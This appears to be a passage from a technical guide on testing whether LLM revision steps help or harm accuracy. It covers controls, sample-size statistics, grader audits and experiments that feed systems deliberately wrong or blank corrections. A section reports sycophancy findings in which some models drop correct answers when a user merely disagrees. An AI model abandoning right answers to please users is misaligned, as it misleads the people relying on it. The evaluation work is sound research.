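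Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026), in *DeFAb*, plan to test whether feedback helps models revise small biological theories. Two groups will each make a proposal and revise it once, with the same limits on calls and output, but only one group will receive feedback on what its proposal implies. They will also record the tokens and time each group uses, since equal limits don't guarantee equal computation. They haven't run the study yet.

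Adding evidence also makes the prompt longer, which can change the answer regardless of what the evidence says. A neutral passage of the same length controls for this, but it is easy to get wrong. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), the first set of irrelevant legal texts was only about a quarter as long as the retrieved ones, and the researchers had to rebuild it. White space is a poor substitute for neutral text because it can lower accuracy much more. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a small model scored 59.1% on exam questions without padding, 57.5% with neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of white space.

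Real passages that rank low for the question are a better choice. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, gave small models one passage containing the answer and 19 closely related passages without it. Phi-2 scored 52.5% with the answer passage alone and 24.5% with all 20 passages. Replacing 15 of the 19 with low-ranked passages of the same length raised its score only to 30.5%, so most of the loss remained.

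A model can pick up an answer even from unrelated text. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model's accuracy fell by 16.4 points when its prompt contained solutions to other problems, and 104 of its 192 wrong answers matched an answer in those solutions. A tester should therefore check how many of the new wrong answers appear in the neutral passage.

The next table shows how to read the controls, using invented counts for 700 right drafts and 300 wrong ones.

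| What the model receives | Right turned wrong | Wrong turned right | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 14 | 24 | +10 |
| Neutral passage | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Retrieved evidence | 28 | 75 | +47 |

Revision with evidence gains 47 correct answers over the draft, but a plain retry, without searching, would have gained 10 of those. The plain retry also accounts for half of the harmful changes. If the retry had gained 45 correct answers, the developer could skip the search.

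It also helps to run the step on a set in which every draft is right, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did with their 100 true claims. Every question can then reveal harm, so measuring a low harm rate takes fewer questions. The main test is still needed because this set can't show whether the step corrects wrong drafts.

### How many questions the test needs

Harmful changes can be too rare to show up in a small test. Huang and Deng's system, CounterRefine, made 8 right answers wrong in 4,326 questions. At that rate, a test of 300 questions would produce about 0.6 harmful changes on average, with a 57% chance of producing none. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 1,620 questions, or about 1,030 if every draft answer is right.

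If a test of *n* correct drafts finds no harmful changes, the true harm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Under the break-even rule, revision improves accuracy only if the harm rate is below *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*, where *c* is the correction rate and *a* is the share of drafts that are correct before revision. The table uses CounterRefine's correction rate of 11.5%.

| Share of drafts that are right | Harm rate must be below | Right drafts to test, if none turn wrong |
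|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3% | 235 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 500 |
| 99% | 0.12% | 2,600 |

A single harmful change raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so it's wise to test more drafts than the table requires.

Small tests can also give inaccurate estimates of the gain. On 100 SimpleQA questions, CounterRefine gained 10 points with Claude and 14 with GPT-5, compared with 4.0 and 5.8 on the full set. With Claude, a gap that large would occur in only about one in a hundred random samples, so those 100 questions may not have been typical.

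The standard way to test whether a gain could be chance is McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose outcome changed. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, of which a new method fixes 8 and breaks 1. The other 11 have the same outcome under both methods, so they don't help to show which is better. If the new method had no real advantage, each of the 9 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, is

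2 × (1 + 9) / 2⁹ = 20 / 512 = 0.039

This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the gain is statistically significant even though the test is tiny.

The same test can compare revision with evidence against a plain retry. With Claude on HotpotQA, CounterRefine got four more answers right than simple reconsideration did, but this difference can't be significant. Even if the two methods disagreed on only those four questions, the p-value would be 2 / 2⁴ = 0.125, and any further disagreements would raise it.

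To plan a test, a developer can estimate the smallest gain that it would detect 80% of the time. Following *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), this is about

2.8 × √(*d*/*n*)

where *d* is the share of questions whose outcome changes and *n* is the number of questions. CounterRefine changed 4.3% of outcomes, so a test of 300 questions could detect a gain of about 3.4 points, and the full set could detect one of 0.9. Comparing outcomes question by question also saves effort. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that this needs less than half as many questions, in the median case, as treating the two sets of answers as unrelated.

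Questions about the same person or from the same web page may succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Cooper and colleagues plan to treat each group of related tasks as a unit when they calculate uncertainty.

A revision step can produce a significant gain and still make many harmful changes, because the test shows only that corrections outnumber them. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that revision is harmless, because the test may have been too small. Showing that revision lowers accuracy by less than some margin *m* takes a separate sample-size calculation. The formula in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives about 6.2*d*/*m*² questions if the true effect is zero. With CounterRefine's *d* of 4.3% and a margin of one percentage point, that is about 2,700 questions.

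### Giving the system bad feedback on purpose

Ordinary questions may produce too few misleading documents to show how a system handles them, so a tester can supply some. Bang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this with a system that stores experts' corrections and shows them to Llama 3 8B when a related question comes up. Each correction contains a question, the right answer and a supporting passage. They then spoiled the corrections in several ways:

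- Wrong: a quarter, half or three quarters of the corrections gave a false answer.
- Blank: the answer was missing.
- Vague: a long explanation only implied the answer.
- Conflicting: the system stored both a right and a wrong correction for the same question.

The scores below are exact match for the first two datasets and F1 for HotpotQA. Every row after the first uses automatically retrieved passages as support.

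| Corrections | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experts' corrections | 36.2 | 76.8 | 44.8 |
| All right | 49.2 | 81.6 | 52.5 |
| 25% wrong | 48.7 | 81.0 | 49.9 |
| 50% wrong | 44.1 | 78.0 | 42.6 |
| 75% wrong | 37.2 | 74.8 | 32.5 |
| Blank | 33.2 | 77.2 | 37.1 |
| Vague | 34.7 | 77.5 | 39.8 |
| Conflicting | 43.9 | 78.2 | 42.4 |

Bang and colleagues emphasize that performance declines gradually as the share of wrong corrections rises. But on HotpotQA, every kind of bad feedback except the mildest made the system perform worse than it had before the corrections. If we draw a straight line between the measured points, the corrections stop helping when about 42% are wrong on HotpotQA and about 59% on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, they still helped slightly when 75% were wrong.

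Blank corrections lowered scores on Natural Questions by 16 points, a larger drop than when three quarters of the corrections gave wrong answers. This is because the remaining quarter still gave the right answer, while blank corrections gave none.

These numbers don't apply directly to a revision system, because the model had no draft of its own to revise and the scores combine corrections with harmful changes. A tester can still apply the same conditions to saved drafts. Suppose a draft correctly gives the release date of season 3 of "Grace and Frankie" as March 24, 2017. A wrong critique would state that it came out on January 19, 2018. A blank critique would reject the draft's date without giving another, a vague one would discuss the release history at length, and a conflicting set would support both dates. Testing all four conditions on right and wrong drafts separately gives a harm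 rate and a correction rate for each. The wrong critiques should include believable errors like this one, since models reject implausible ones more easily.

### Why one rate of changed answers is not enough

Some tests report only how often a model changes its answer after an objection, which is often called its flip rate. Huang and Zhang examined the limits of this measure using eleven models and about 760,000 controlled replays. Their protocol, SycoLens, replays a question, an earlier answer and one scripted user reply. A control omits only the reply. They calculate the reply's effect as the share of answers that change with it minus the share that change without it.

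The result depends heavily on what the user says. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed 38.1 percentage points more of its answers when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 4.7 points more when the user mildly disputed the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, mild dispute had the larger effect, at 21.7 points compared with 13.1 for the opposite opinion. Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of reply were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. A model that keeps its answers when a user states the opposite opinion may therefore still change them when a critic only expresses doubt.

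Test results also depend on the mix of questions. Effects were roughly 40 points larger on questions where a model's repeated answers differed than on those where they all agreed, so a test made up of easy questions could make a model look much steadier than it would be on hard ones. A tester can have the model draft several answers to each question and report results separately for questions where the drafts agree and those where they differ.

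A flip rate also counts corrections and harmful changes together. Arithmetic problems make it possible to separate them, because the right answers are known. When a user stated the opposite opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51.1 percentage points more often than right ones. Sonnet often redid the calculation, and most of the replies that showed the new calculation ended with the right answer. Haiku gave up right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones, usually without showing any calculation.

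Huang and Zhang used scripted remarks rather than retrieved evidence, and most of the models ran without visible reasoning, so their figures don't predict the harm rate of a revision system. But because their results depended on wording, it makes sense to test with the critique style and answer format that the finished system will use.

### Checking the grader

A grader can report errors the system didn't make, or miss errors it did. FactCorrector is especially vulnerable to this because the critic that guides its edits also scores the result, using the same language model. Suppose the critic misreads the "Grace and Frankie" passage and labels the right date false, so the reviser changes it to January 19, 2018. If the grader misreads the passage the same way, it records the harmful change as a correction. Repeating the test probably won't expose the error, because the critic and the grader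 are likely to agree again.

A better check compares the answers with reference answers produced without the critic. Where none exist, a different model can grade the answers against separately collected sources, but it may share a misconception with the critic. People therefore need to check some of the answers too, without knowing which is the draft and which is the revision.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) show how to audit an automatic grader. They used GPT-5 mini to classify errors in research reports and checked its labels against human labels for 50 sentences. Two people independently labelled each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The grader matched the final label 76% of the time, but with only 50 sentences, the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 86%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement,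 was 0.62 between the grader and the final labels and 0.71 between the first two people.

Even a much better grader could make more errors than there are harmful changes to find. CounterRefine had about 2,756 correct drafts. If a grader judged every final answer afresh and wrongly rejected 1% of the correct ones, it would report about 28 harmful changes that never happened, compared with 8 real ones. Giving unchanged answers the same grade as their drafts removes most of this error, because CounterRefine changed only about 242 answers. A person could check all of those.

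Word overlap isn't a good substitute for checking whether a revision changed a claim's meaning in longer answers, since the revision may only reword the claim. With Mixtral, on the 100 true claims, RAC's revisions had an average overlap score of 0.54 with the originals and FactCorrector's had 0.89, yet a separate model judged that both systems preserved the meaning of 87 claims.
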